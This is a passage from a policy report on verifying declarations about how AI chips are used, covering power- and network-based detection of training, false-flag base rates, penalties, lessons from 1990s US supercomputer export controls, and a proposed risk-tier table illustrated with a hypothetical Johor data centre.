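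The recordings of declared work are the other weak point. When Kimpson left idle time out of them, the program raised the alarm for almost all of the time the chip was idle, which an inspector would notice. Including undeclared training in the recordings is worse, because there is no sign that anything is wrong. Kimpson used 340 five-second recordings to set the alarm level, and adding only 18 of training made the program miss one form of hidden training completely. The authority would therefore have to watch the operator make the recordings, and later run some training to test the alarm.

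An alarm also means only that the work is undeclared. That suits a declaration scheme, but it suits operators whose work rarely changes better than others. A weather service runs the same few programs all year, while the Johor operator's tenants change their work every week, and the operator would need a new recording for each new kind of work.

#### From one chip to a whole building

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) considers using a single meter for the whole building, because clamping a probe to every chip would be expensive. In a large training job, thousands of chips compute together and then pause to exchange results, about once a second, and the building's power use rises and falls with them. In simulations, the method detected at least 96% of undisguised training jobs in five minutes, with a 1% false-alarm rate. There are 288 five-minute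 periods in a day, so a data centre that was not training AI would still set off about three false alarms daily. The paper addresses this by combining the periods into one running test.

The best disguise found varies the amount of work in each round, which hid the training in up to 73% of the five-minute periods. Over a full day, a running test still caught 87% of the jobs disguised this way, with a false-alarm rate of about one in a thousand. In a small experiment, training with this disguise needed 93% more computing to reach the same result, which leaves cheating possible but gives a cheat less reason to try.

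The Johor data centre would be a harder case than the simulation, in which one job used 90% of the computing power. Its operator has declared that a fifth of the chips will be used for training, for several customers. A rhythm in the power supply would be consistent with that declaration, but the authority would want to know whether training had grown from a fifth to a third. Some work other than training has a similar rhythm, including large batches of requests to a finished model.

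#### Network records

The traffic between chips may also show what they are doing. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), tapping the links of individual chips would be very difficult, while tapping the links between servers is more practical but reveals less. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that would record a hash of all data entering and leaving the building. The authority could later choose a declared job and ask the operator to show that it matches the recorded hashes. This would protect customers' data until the authority had a reason to check a job, but the device is only a design so far, and no detection rates are available.

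#### Chips that vouch for their own work

A more ambitious proposal would put each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that monitors it. The second processor could confirm a statement such as "this job used fewer than 10^26 operations" without revealing anything else. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, are confident that some version is feasible, but several technical problems remain. Ansari cites an estimate of up to four years to develop such hardware and another four to deploy it widely, and the chips already in Johor would not have it.

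For now, monitoring can help a cloud provider find tenants who train models while claiming to do something else. The evidence for monitoring operators comes from single chips and simulations, and is too weak to justify revoking an authorisation. Power and traffic measurements cannot show whether a model is meant for civilian or military use.

### Why most flags would be wrong

Even a fairly good check produces mostly false alarms when few declarations are false. In a hypothetical case, an authority receives 1,000 declarations, of which 20 are false. Its check catches 70% of the false ones and wrongly flags 10% of the true ones, so it flags 14 false declarations and 98 true ones.

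| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False declarations | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| True declarations | 98 | 882 | 980 |
| Total | 112 | 888 | 1,000 |

Only 14 of the 112 flags are right, so if the authority suspended every operator it flagged, it would punish seven honest companies for each dishonest one. But a flag raises the chance that a declaration is false from 2% to 12.5%, which is enough to justify asking for the billing logs.

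Even with a better check on declarations, most flags could be wrong. If the check had the rates that Rahman and Tajdari measured for undisguised work (about 99% of training caught and 3% of other work wrongly flagged), it would produce about 50 flags, of which 20 would be right. If disguises cut its detection rate to 43%, only 9 of about 39 flags would be right.

A second check on the flagged cases raises the share of correct flags faster. If the auditors applied another test, with the same error rates as the first, to the 112 flagged declarations, about 10 false ones and 10 true ones would still be flagged, so half the remaining flags would be correct. This assumes that the two tests fail for different reasons. A front company convincing enough to pass a comparison with company records would probably pass a second check of the same records, so the next step should use different evidence,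 such as billing logs or a visit.

The authority should spend most of its audits on flagged declarations. If it audited 112 declarations chosen at random instead of the 112 flagged ones, it would expect to find about 2 false ones instead of 14. But it should keep some audits random, because the six false declarations that its check missed look like any others. If it also audits 40 of the 888 unflagged declarations, the expected number of false ones is about 0.3, so it will probably find none. Even then, the false rate among unflagged declarations could be as high as about 7%. Over several years, the authority would learn from the random audits how much its check misses. Random audits also keep a company that has learned how to avoid being flagged at risk of being audited.

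The chance of an audit should also increase with the size of the data centre. A false declaration for 4,000 chips matters more than one for 200, so the largest data centres should be audited every year, whether or not they have been flagged.

### What an unverified declaration is worth

The authority will never check most declarations thoroughly, and parts of the others can't be checked at all. The signature still has some value, mainly because the signer can face consequences later if the declaration proves false.

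In the US, a person who knowingly and wilfully makes a materially false statement to a federal agency can go to prison for up to five years. The 2018 export control Act allows up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine for wilful violations. BIS can also impose civil penalties without proving a crime. The export regulations forbid false or misleading statements in export control documents, and they treat a statement as continuing, so the signer must tell BIS when an important fact changes. A new scheme should state that its declarations are export control documents, because otherwise a defendant would surely argue that they aren't.

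These penalties deter people the authority can reach. BIS can fine a foreign company without another government's help, but a prison sentence requires an arrest, and often extradition. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors had two of the three defendants in custody on the day they unsealed the indictment. A manager in Johor who never travels to the US might not worry much about a US prison sentence, which is a good reason for Malaysia to have its own penalty for lying on the form.

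The declaration also gives investigators a record. Suppose a former employee reports in 2029 that the "sea forecasts" in Johor were really missile simulations. Investigators could start from a dated statement that names the project and the person who signed, rather than having to work out what the operator knew about its customer two years earlier. They must still show that the signer knew the statement was false, and companies often give the form to a junior employee who knows very little. The scheme should therefore require a director to sign, after putting the form's questions to the people running the project.

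The third benefit is that sellers and operators find it harder to claim ignorance. BIS guidance already forbids what it calls self-blinding. Avellar and Grunewald give the example of a company telling its sales staff to discourage customers from discussing how they will use the chips. If the use has to be stated on the form, someone has to ask about it. An exporter who then reads "weather forecasting" on an order designed for training language models has a warning sign on file, and will struggle to explain why it shipped anyway.

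A signed declaration can also protect the people it was meant to expose. An exporter with doubts about a buyer could collect a reassuring declaration, stop asking questions and later present it as proof of good faith. If courts accepted that defence, the scheme would be worse than having no form. Under the rule, a declaration should therefore never cancel other warning signs, and anyone who relies on a customer's answer should have to record how they checked it.

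## Learning from the supercomputer controls of the 1990s

In the 1990s the United States controlled exports of fast computers through a system with most of the parts described so far. The government sorted countries into tiers, made exporters record what buyers wanted the machines for, later demanded advance notice of some sales, and sent officials to see machines after delivery. The General Accounting Office, as GAO was then called, audited the system several times, so there are figures for how well each part worked.

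### Tiers and civilian buyers

Officials rated these "high-performance computers" in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. A good desktop computer in 1998 reached about 400 MTOPS. In January 1996 the Clinton administration raised the threshold for most controls from 1,500 to 2,000 MTOPS and set up four tiers, which GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) describes.

| Tier | Countries | Examples | When an exporter needed an individual licence |
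|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28 | Western Europe, Japan, Canada | Never |
| 2 | 106 | Latin America, South Korea, South-East Asia | Above 10,000 MTOPS |
| 3 | 50 | China, Russia, India, Israel | Above 2,000 MTOPS for military or weapons-related users, above 7,000 for civilians |
| 4 | 7 | Iran, Iraq, North Korea | Almost always, and officials presumed denial |

Tier 3 came closest to a declaration scheme. For computers between 2,000 and 7,000 MTOPS, an exporter could ship to a civilian user under a licence exception, a kind of general authorisation, but needed an individual licence to ship the same machine to a military laboratory. The exporter had to decide which kind of buyer it had, record the end user and end use, and report to the Commerce Department every quarter. Commerce approved 395 computer licences in fiscal year 1995 and 42 in 1997.

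Exporters were not good at checking who would use their computers and for what. Seventeen computers went illegally to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory, and an IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty to 17 counts of breaking export law and was fined the maximum of $8.5 million. Some industry and government officials told GAO that companies lacked the information to tell civilian from military users, particularly in China. The records were also poor. One company listed the end use of several machines as "resale" and supplied statements from its resellers instead of from the people who would use the computers. Another did better by requiring its resellers, by contract, to collect statements from the final users.

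### Ten days to object

Congress responded in the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 1998, which gave the government a chance to look at each buyer before the sale. The text in U.S. Code's *Title 50* sets out the procedure:

1. The exporter notified Commerce of a planned sale above 2,000 MTOPS to a Tier 3 country.
2. Within 24 hours, Commerce passed the notice to the Defense, Energy and State Departments and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency.
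3. Any of the five could object in writing within ten days, and the exporter then needed an individual licence.
4. If nobody objected, the exporter could ship.

Samuel Berger, the president's national security adviser, had warned that this "could create a bureaucratic logjam". The Wisconsin Project's *New U.S. Controls on Supercomputers* replied that companies were exporting only about two such computers a week. But exporters filed 938 notices in the first 13 months or so, about 16 a week.

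According to GAO's *Export Controls* (1999), the agencies let 828 of these sales proceed, sent back nine incomplete notices and required licence applications for the other 101. Commerce approved 16 of those applications, denied six and returned 79 without a decision. A returned application blocked the sale, but some were returned only because the customer had cancelled or the exporter had replaced the machine with one below 2,000 MTOPS, which needed no licence.

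So the agencies objected to about one in nine sales that exporters believed were for civilians. This is not the share of buyers that were secretly weapons laboratories, because many of the objections concerned Chinese telecommunications companies, which arms-control officials thought were close to the military as a group, and others followed the sanctions on India after its 1998 nuclear tests. The clearest successes were objections to nine proposed sales to buyers who had already received American machines without a licence under the earlier rules. Commerce replied that these were only 2.61% of the earlier unlicensed exports, but the government had had no chance to stop any of those exports.

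### Visits after delivery

The same law required Commerce to visit every computer above 2,000 MTOPS exported to a Tier 3 country, but in the first year it visited only 27% of them.

| Country | Machines exported | Machines visited |
|---|---|---|
| China | 191 | 1 |
| Israel | 82 | 42 |
| Russia | 33 | 21 |
| India | 29 | 20 |
| United Arab Emirates | 20 | 11 |
| 14 other countries | 35 | 9 |
| Total | 390 | 104 |

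China accounts for most of the gap. Its government refused all visits until the June 1998 agreement, citing sovereignty, and still would not accept visits to the 105 machines that had arrived before then. Another 82 arrived after the agreement without the Chinese end-user certificate it required. US rules did not make exporters obtain the certificate until February 1999. Outside China, officials visited about half the machines.

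Britain, France and Germany, though allies, also refused to let American officials make these checks. They did the checks themselves and sent the results to Washington.

The visit guidelines were sensible. Officials noted the serial number and address, asked who had remote access and why, and considered whether the security looked "overly strict for a commercial facility". Commerce rated all 104 completed visits favourable, meaning an official had seen the machine and noticed nothing inconsistent with the permission. In another check, still unfinished, officials found that a distributor had apparently sold two computers to a military user.

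In 1998 GAO concluded that visits, as officials then made them, verified a computer's location but not its use. It gave no count of visits that established what a machine was computing. Experts at the Energy Department's laboratories said that a user could easily hide the real work, and that the visiting officials lacked the computer training to detect it. An expert could have examined the machine's internal data, but that would have been expensive and intrusive.

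More visits would not necessarily have fixed this. GAO later examined checks on all kinds of dual-use goods sent to countries of concern in 2000–2002 and found much the same weakness, according to the trade publication FreightWaves. Commerce checked about 6% of these goods, and its officials often didn't look at the licence conditions they were supposed to check.

### The security safeguard plan

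For riskier computers, the United States also required the buyer to agree in writing to a set of rules, and this requirement is still law. BIS's *Supplement No. 2 to Part 748* requires anyone applying to send a high-performance computer to a Tier 3 country, or to Cuba, Iran, North Korea or Syria, to include a security safeguard plan signed by the end user. The requirement also covers parts for upgrading a computer already there.

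An archived template, BIS's *Sample of a "Standard" Security Safeguard Plan (SSP)*, shows what the end user signs. The fictional applicant is a company in Atlantis that wants a server for "underwater weather forecasting". On its own letterhead, it promises to:

- use the computer only for activities that BIS has approved, and never for nuclear explosives, missiles that could carry weapons of mass destruction, or chemical or biological weapons facilities
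- get permission before moving the computer, upgrading it or linking it to others to make it more powerful
- keep it in a secure building under round-the-clock monitoring
- allow no remote access without permission to anyone who could create, load or run a program
- keep usage logs for at least two years
- admit inspectors at short notice and let them examine the programs, logs and list of users.

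A full security safeguard plan is much stronger than a statement of purpose because it gives inspectors a right to evidence about use. But BIS asked most commercial buyers only for a certification, according to its *Security Safeguard Plans (SSPs)*. The government also made little use of its rights under the full plans. In 1998 Commerce officials told GAO that they no longer reviewed computer logs, had made no short-notice visits and did no remote monitoring. They considered monitoring the plans the exporter's job.

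The tier list is also out of date. The current BIS version no longer has a Tier 2 and puts Malaysia in Tier 1, so the Johor operator would not have to sign a safeguard plan. Yet BIS has just begun requiring a licence for AI chips going to Malaysia. The paragraphs on AI chips in the same supplement require a purchase order and the total TPP, but don't mention a safeguard plan.

Exporters must still report to BIS after sending a computer above a set speed to a Tier 3 country. The form, described in eCFR's *High performance computers*, covers the end user, the serial numbers and the speed, but has no field for what the computer is being used for.

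### A speed limit that kept moving

The weakest part of the system was the measure that determined which computers it covered. The table shows the level above which a civilian buyer in Tier 3 needed a licence.

| Announced | MTOPS |
|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The speed limit rose five times in two and a half years, 27-fold overall. In August 2000 the administration also abolished the lower limit for military users in Tier 3. From then on, the same limit applied whether a buyer declared itself civilian or military, although end-use controls on weapons of mass destruction remained.

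GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) reports that manufacturers expected to sell an ordinary single processor rated at 6,100 MTOPS that autumn, three times the level at which controls had begun in 1996. Buyers could also link cheap computers into a cluster. Engineers had built clusters from readily available parts that reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the new limit. GAO called the control system "ineffective" for this reason. Experts at the Los Alamos laboratory cautioned that running a cluster was harder than building one, because staff had to do by hand much of what the supplier's software did on a commercial machine.

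Officials defended each increase by forecasting what would soon be on sale. Congress also required them to address military uses, but the August 2000 justification discussed only 22 of the 172 military applications that an earlier government-sponsored study had found running on computers up to the new level. The forecasts could also be wrong. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) examined an increase from 85,000 to 190,000 MTOPS, which officials had based on the expectation that machines with 32 of Intel's Itanium processors would be widely available. IT World Canada reports that GAO later surveyed ten companies and found only one that had such a machine.

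In 2006 BIS replaced MTOPS with a new measure, "adjusted peak performance" (Federal Register, *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance*, 2006), and BIS was still raising the limit ten years later. The 3,967 high-performance computers that American companies exported between January 1996 and September 1997 had a combined rating of just over 15 million MTOPS, or 15 trillion operations a second. One H100 can do 67 trillion 64-bit operations a second, so although the measures aren't identical, a single chip in Johor is probably faster than all of those machines together.

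### Failure, or a useful warning system?

One reading is that the controls failed because computing became a commodity and nobody could see how buyers used it. In 1995, a Stanford University study for the Commerce and Defense Departments argued that computers up to 7,000 MTOPS would be uncontrollable by 1997. Commerce agreed and called the old policy "a relic of the Cold War".

In 1998 GAO thought this was premature. It found no empirical evidence for the claim in the study, and concluded that Tier 3 countries could not readily buy machines above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign suppliers without restrictions. American companies dominated the overseas market, and Japan and Germany had their own controls. By 2000 clusters had weakened that argument, and GAO judged that the controls could not keep powerful computing from countries of concern.

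The other reading is that the controls deterred some buyers and gave the government information about many more. The notices are good evidence that the government gained information. They worked without anyone seeing inside a computer, because the agencies could compare a buyer's name with intelligence that the exporter didn't have. The evidence for deterrence is weaker. A buyer in Israel or India had some reason to fear a visit, but a buyer in China had almost none, and GAO couldn't count any diversions the controls prevented.

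The two interpretations mostly concern different parts of the system. The speed limit could not restrict computing power for long, and officials could not learn from the visits how it was used. The advance notices did help officials identify buyers, and probably would have even if each machine had been less important.

### What carries over to AI data centres

The commodity problem is less severe for now. A buyer in 2000 could assemble a useful cluster from office computers. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that spreading the work across many home computers is unlikely ever to be feasible, so governments can concentrate on data centres. Data centres are also expensive. The Johor chips would fill 512 eight-chip servers, which would cost about $200 million at $400,000 each. An inspector can see all of them in one building, whereas the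 390 computers of 1998 were scattered across 19 countries.

Clustering could still be a problem because, as Ansari notes, chip controls provide no way to stop buyers from combining weaker chips. Suppose an operator installs 10,000 chips, each with a TPP of 4,000 and too little performance relative to its size to meet the second US test. None of the chips would be listed, but together they would have 40 million TPP, more than three times the suggested filing level. The total that triggers a declaration should therefore include AI chips below the licensing threshold.

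Better software may also let people do the same work with less computing. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* argues that those with the most computing will stay ahead and can use their lead to build defences, so governing the most advanced systems at any given time is probably enough. This is reasonable for the largest models, but less so for sensitive domains. In 1998, for example, the Energy Department concluded that personal computers were adequate for designing rudimentary nuclear weapons.

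Use is harder to check in an AI data centre than in a 1990s supercomputer, which often had one owner and a fairly stable purpose. The safeguard plan's rule on remote access would be unworkable in Johor if BIS had to approve each of the reseller's sixty customers. The plan's definition of access is still useful, though. It covers people who can run their own programs, but not those who only enter data into an approved program, as a bank's customers do. Applied to AI, it would cover a tenant who rents chips but probably not someone who asks a finished chatbot a question.

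The Chinese visits suggest that the authority should agree on access for inspectors before the chips leave, because it has less to bargain with once they are running. It could make a shipment to Johor conditional on Malaysia's written consent to inspections, or on Malaysia's agreement to inspect the site itself and share the results, as Britain, France and Germany did.

The inspection threshold also has to move with the notice threshold. When the administration raised the notice threshold in 1999, Commerce still had to visit every new machine above 2,000 MTOPS, and it warned that this would soon be impossible. Congress later tied the two thresholds together. Commerce also complained that the visits took staff away from investigations, although it could not name an investigation that they had harmed.

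For a data centre, some of those staff would need to know how to read usage logs. The safeguard plan already gave the government the right to see the logs, and training a few officials to read them would have cost much less than visiting hundreds more machines to record their serial numbers.

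## Sorting declarations into risk tiers

The 1996 supercomputer rules sorted buyers by country and, within one group of countries, by whether they were civilian or military. The Johor form gives officials many more answers to sort by. They need a rule that uses those answers to assign each declaration to one of a few risk tiers, each with its own conditions.

### What a tier can rest on

| Factor | Why it matters | US rule that has used it |
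|---|---|---|
| Destination | Some governments police diversion better than others | The five-country licence requirement of November 2026 |
| Ownership of the user | A parent company can direct the work or take the results home | The licence requirement for companies with a parent in an arms-embargoed country or Macau |
| Size | More chips can train or run a more capable model | The yearly allowance of 26.9 million TPP (rescinded) |
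| Workload type | Training produces a model that can leave the building | The exclusion for commercial recommender systems |
| Sensitive domain | A few chips may be enough to do harm | The end-use controls on missiles and weapons of mass destruction |
| Security of the site | Thieves want the chips, and hackers want the models | The approved data-centre status of 2024 |
| Past compliance | A company that has broken the rules may do so again | Entity List designation, which BIS threatens for anyone who helps evade the November 2026 rule |

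Officials can check destination, ownership and size against records, but for workload and domain they rely mostly on the operator's word. The ownership requirement is also well established, since BIS introduced it on 17 November 2023. Officials need to visit a site to assess its security. They can't use past compliance to judge a new company, and front companies are usually new.

In January 2025 BIS published a list that combined several of these factors. It applied to some less tightly controlled chips, which exporters could send to arms-embargoed countries after notifying BIS. Officials would consider the buyer's military or intelligence ties, the chip's speed and memory bandwidth, whether the chips would be part of a cluster, and the size of the data centre. They would also consider whether a company from the US or certain partner countries would use the chips internally. The list did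 not weight the factors, so an exporter could not predict the result. That is tolerable when an official reads every notice, but a general authorisation needs a rule that companies can apply on their own.

### How the United States has drawn tiers

#### Three groups of countries, January 2025

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), better known as the AI Diffusion Rule, put every country into one of three groups.

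| Group | Members | Terms for advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| Favoured | The US, Canada, the UK, Norway, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and ten EU members (Belgium, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden) | No individual licence for companies both located and headquartered in the group, if they certified limits on use and transfer |
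| Middle | All countries in neither of the other groups | A cap of 790 million TPP per country for 2025 to 2027, with exemptions |
| Restricted | China, the other arms-embargoed countries and Macau | Officials presumed denial |

The cap equalled about 49,900 H100s per country, which the Washington think tank CSIS rounds to 50,000 in *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*. India and Iceland had the same cap. BIS could at most double it for a government that gave security assurances.

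Several kinds of chips did not count towards the cap, including small orders within the yearly allowance. Chips for private companies that developed, made or stored chips and servers were also exempt, as long as the companies did not use them to train AI models.

The largest exemption was for data-centre companies that passed intensive vetting. A vetted company from the middle group received its own allocation in each country, rising from 633 million TPP in early 2025 to 5,064 million in 2027, or about 320,000 H100s. BIS set these figures to keep such clusters roughly a year behind the size needed to train the most advanced models. A vetted company from the favoured group could build in most of the world, but it could put at most 25% of its computing power outside the group and at most 7% in any one country outside the group. American companies also had to keep at least half of their computing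 power in the US.

If the Johor operator had bought its chips under this framework without being vetted, the chips would have taken up 8.2% of Malaysia's cap, whether they were used to forecast rain or to train language models. BIS never enforced the framework and formally rescinded it in November 2026.

#### Tiers by size, early 2026

The Commerce Department's draft from early 2026 would have sorted buyers by the number of chips they wanted. According to Capacity's *Washington* (2026), the draft would have extended the licence requirement from about 40 countries to nearly all of them, with the lightest review for orders of up to 1,000 GB300 chips. American cloud companies would have faced the same requirement abroad as their foreign rivals.

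Tiers based on order size are easier on small buyers, but they place a weapons laboratory that wants 100 chips in a lower risk tier than a weather service that wants 2,000. Capacity warned that officials might shelve the draft, which is not known to have become a rule.

#### Five countries, November 2026

The rule that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did issue returned to sorting risk by country. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS says present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. Chips for companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the US are exempt if the sender files the required reports.

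This requirement does not apply to the 4,096 chips already in Johor. But because the operator has a Malaysian parent, it would need a licence to add even one more H100. An American company nearby could add thousands for the same work without one, although it too would need a licence to provide more than 12 million TPP to Chinese customers.

### Tiers by country or by use

Both the Biden and Trump administrations have relied on country tiers. In 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) argued that the risk of theft or diversion varies by destination and exists even when a vetted company operates in an allied country with strong controls. In November 2026 BIS described its new licensing policy as using "more focused and effective destination-based" controls. Country tiers are simple to apply because an exporter can determine the tier from the delivery address. They also give governments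 a reason to improve enforcement, since BIS may downgrade countries that tolerate evasion.

Enforcement differs between countries. Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told parliament that the authorities lack proper records of chip customers and need the importers' names from the US (*Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list*, The News International, 2026). A government that doesn't know who has the chips will struggle to stop anyone from re-exporting them. This is also a good argument for declarations, which would give Malaysia the list it has requested from Washington.

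It is harder to judge whether BIS chose the right five countries. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) objects that the rule gives no country-by-country evidence for the choice.

The main objection to country tiers is that they penalise honest users for where they are located. Mustaffa (2026) reports in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* that Malaysia attracted RM123.5 billion of data-centre and cloud investment in the first nine months of 2026, and that the new rule may endanger projects that depend on Chinese demand for AI. CNA's *US AI chip export curbs* (2026) reports that Indonesia is reviewing the possible effects and that analysts there warn of harm to investment and operations.

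Companies may also apply a country tier more broadly than the law requires, as in Nvidia's reported halt to server shipments to four of the five countries. In *Nvidia’s manufacturing partners halt server shipments to SEA*, Tanner names Dell and Supermicro among the server makers involved and says it was unclear whether the halt was temporary. If the report is right, the halt would have blocked deliveries to legitimate buyers, such as a hospital in Bangkok, as well as to smugglers.

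The rule also creates political friction, although Malaysia has cooperated with much of it. AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) reports that Johari said operators should comply. His government planned to notify 117 approved data-centre projects once Washington had officially communicated its requirements, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026). But The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim accepts the rule only for American firms and rejects limits on investors from elsewhere. His position is nearly the opposite of the five-country requirement, which exempts American companies and makes the others apply.

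Morrison Foerster write that BIS dropped the 2025 framework amid protests from industry and from US partners and allies. The list of favoured countries helps to explain why close allies objected. It left out seventeen EU members, including Poland and Portugal, even though goods move freely within the bloc.

Sorting by use would be fairer to the hospital in Bangkok. No government or organisation is known to have proposed it as the main basis for tiers of AI chips, but BIS has accepted it in small ways, such as the recommender exclusion and the exemption for companies that make or store chips. Morrison Foerster say that exemption survived when BIS rescinded the rest of the framework's licence exceptions for chips. An inspector can tell a server factory from a data centre by walking through it, but telling a weather forecast from a missile simulation is much harder. Officials would therefore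 depend on what the filer says. The 1990s record supports this worry, because GAO found that some exporters could not establish who was using their computers.

Inspectors can check a location much more reliably than a purpose, which is a reason to rely more on the declared destination than on the declared use, even though the destination can also be false, as prosecutors allege in the Super Micro case. A reasonable compromise is to let a declared use move a deployment into a stricter tier at once, but to let it cancel another warning sign only after an auditor has confirmed the use.

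### Three ways to combine the factors

#### A points score

Officials could give each factor 0 to 3 points and add them up. In the hypothetical scores below, up to 5 points means tier 1 (the lightest), 6 to 11 means tier 2, 12 to 16 means tier 3, and 17 or more means tier 4. The missile maker is a French company with 64 H100s, good security and a clean record.

| Factor | Johor, Chinese-owned tenant at 15% | Johor, tenant at 20% | French missile maker |
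|---|---|---|---|
| Destination | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Ownership of the users | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Size | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Workload type | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sensitive domain | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Security of the site | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Past compliance | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 10 | 11 | 4 |

The missile maker ends up in the lightest tier because its good marks on other factors outweigh its work on weapons. Johor stays in tier 2 even when its tenant crosses the US licensing threshold. The drafters could fix the first result by giving weapons work 17 points, but then that factor alone would decide the tier and the score would be unnecessary.

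If the government publishes the weights, a company can predict its score, but it can also game it, for example by hiring more guards to offset a risky customer. Secret weights would be harder to game, but no company would know which general authorisation it could use.

#### The worst factor decides

Officials could instead grade each factor from tier 1 to tier 4 and give the deployment the worst of those grades. Companies could easily predict the result, and good fencing could not offset a bad grade for weapons work.

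But this rule pushes many deployments into the top tier. Suppose that each of the seven factors has a 10% chance of getting the worst grade, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.9^7 ≈ 52%

In practice, bad grades would tend to occur together, which would lower the figure. The rule also gives operators little reason to improve. If Malaysia had a grade of 3, every Malaysian site would be in tier 3 or above, and a better security system could not move any of them below that tier.

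#### A decision table

A decision table lists the conditions for each tier, including combinations of factors. For example, a site in a country with a high risk of diversion could go into tier 3 without a security audit and tier 2 with one. The operator can look up its site's tier and see what it would have to change to move to another.

Seven factors with three possible answers each give 3^7 = 2,187 combinations, so the drafters have to write rules for the important ones and a default for the rest. Someone will eventually find a combination they overlooked. Operators will also stay just below the published thresholds, for instance by renting exactly 757 H100s to Chinese customers. Where a threshold marks a real difference in risk, keeping operators below it is the purpose of the rule, but auditors should still look closely at those that report 757.

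### An illustrative table with four tiers

The table below is illustrative, and only its 12 million threshold comes from current law. An official starts at tier 4 and stops at the first tier where a condition applies. "Listed customers" are those with a parent in an arms-embargoed country or Macau.

| Tier | Any one of these is enough | Permission |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Work on a weapon or operation; a training job above 10^26 operations; more than 12 million TPP for listed customers, not counting recommender systems that an auditor has confirmed; no answer about a large customer's parent; a knowingly false declaration in the past five years | Individual licence only |
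| 3 | Work for a security body, or a user that such a body partly owns, funds or appoints directors to; from 3 to 12 million TPP for listed customers; a user in an unknown sector; work with a listed chemical or organism; a site in a country with a high risk of diversion and no independent security audit in the past year | General authorisation after an official's review |
| 2 | Civil work in a sensitive field; an audited site in a country with a high risk of diversion; more than 50 million TPP in total | General authorisation with standard conditions |
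| 1 | None of the above | General authorisation with the lightest conditions |

This works like a worst-factor rule for the most dangerous answers, such as weapons work, which an audit cannot offset. Unlike that rule, it lets an audit partly offset a risky location.

If one customer or project triggers a higher tier, the operator can declare that part separately, and the official applies the table again to the rest. Otherwise, all 4,096 chips would be subject to the terms set for the navy's forecasts, which need about 20 of them. The official still measures total size across the whole corporate group, so splitting a declaration does not make a data centre count as smaller.

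In Johor, the scheme could cover new chips only if BIS accepted it in place of the five-country requirement. Otherwise, each new shipment would still need an individual licence, even if the data centre were in tier 1 or 2.

#### Four results

| Deployment | Tier | One changed answer | New tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johor, Chinese-owned tenant at 15% | 3 | The tenant grows to 20% | 4 |
| Johor, tenant at 20% | 4 | An auditor confirms that a quarter of the tenant's chips run a recommender system | 3 |
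| Danish university with 800 H100s | 1 | The army pays for a battery project | 3 for that project |
| French missile maker with 64 H100s | 4 | The chips plan repairs for air force transport planes instead | 3 |

The Johor operator's Chinese-owned tenant has 15% of the site's 64.8 million TPP, or 9.7 million, which is enough to put the site in tier 3. The navy's forecasts would also put it in tier 3, so moving them to another computer would not lower the tier while the tenant remained. If the forecasts moved and the tenant left, the site would drop to tier 2, assuming it had passed a security audit. It could not reach tier 1, because it is in Malaysia, has 64.8 million TPP and serves a drug company.

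At 20%, the tenant has 13.0 million TPP and the site moves to tier 4. The operator could apply for an individual licence for the tenant's 819 chips and declare the other 3,277 separately. The navy's forecasts would then be in tier 3 and everything else in tier 2.

The recommender answer can reverse this. If 205 of the tenant's chips suggest products to shoppers, 614 count towards the threshold and the total is 9.7 million TPP again. Because this one answer about workload has such a large effect, the table requires an auditor to confirm it. To avoid the US licence as well, the operator would need BIS to let it subtract those chips.

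The Danish university uses its 800 chips for language research and climate models. At 12.7 million TPP it has to file a declaration, but it meets none of the conditions for tiers 2 to 4. The battery project may use only eight chips and do the same calculations as a civil project, but its declaration still goes to an official because of who funds it. If one declaration had covered both, the battery project's 1% of the chips would have moved the whole university up two tiers.

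The same university in Malaysia would be in tier 2 with a security audit and tier 3 without one. Some of the unfairness of country tiers remains, though an honest operator can reduce it by getting an audit. An audit does not exempt a Malaysian university from the five-country requirement.

The French missile maker is in tier 4 despite having only 1 million TPP. It would need an individual licence, which officials might grant quickly to an ally's contractor. Still, this would be a heavier burden than the 2025 framework, under which a company in France could probably have received the same chips after signing a certificate.

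Tiers 3 and 4 are hardest to tell apart for this company. The air force pays for the work and receives the results whether the project is missile guidance or aircraft repairs, so neither fact separates the two tiers. The company could call its guidance software "navigation research" and claim tier 3. But an official would review the project before the company could use the authorisation, and could ask which vehicle the software is meant to steer.

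## Writing the authorisation codes

If the Johor operator has passed a security audit and declares the parts of its business separately, the Chinese-owned tenant and the navy's forecasts go into tier 3 and everything else goes into tier 2. A tier doesn't permit anything by itself, so the government still has to write a general authorisation, with its own code, for each of the three lower tiers. Each authorisation must be precise enough for a company to decide on its own whether it qualifies.

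### The parts of a general authorisation

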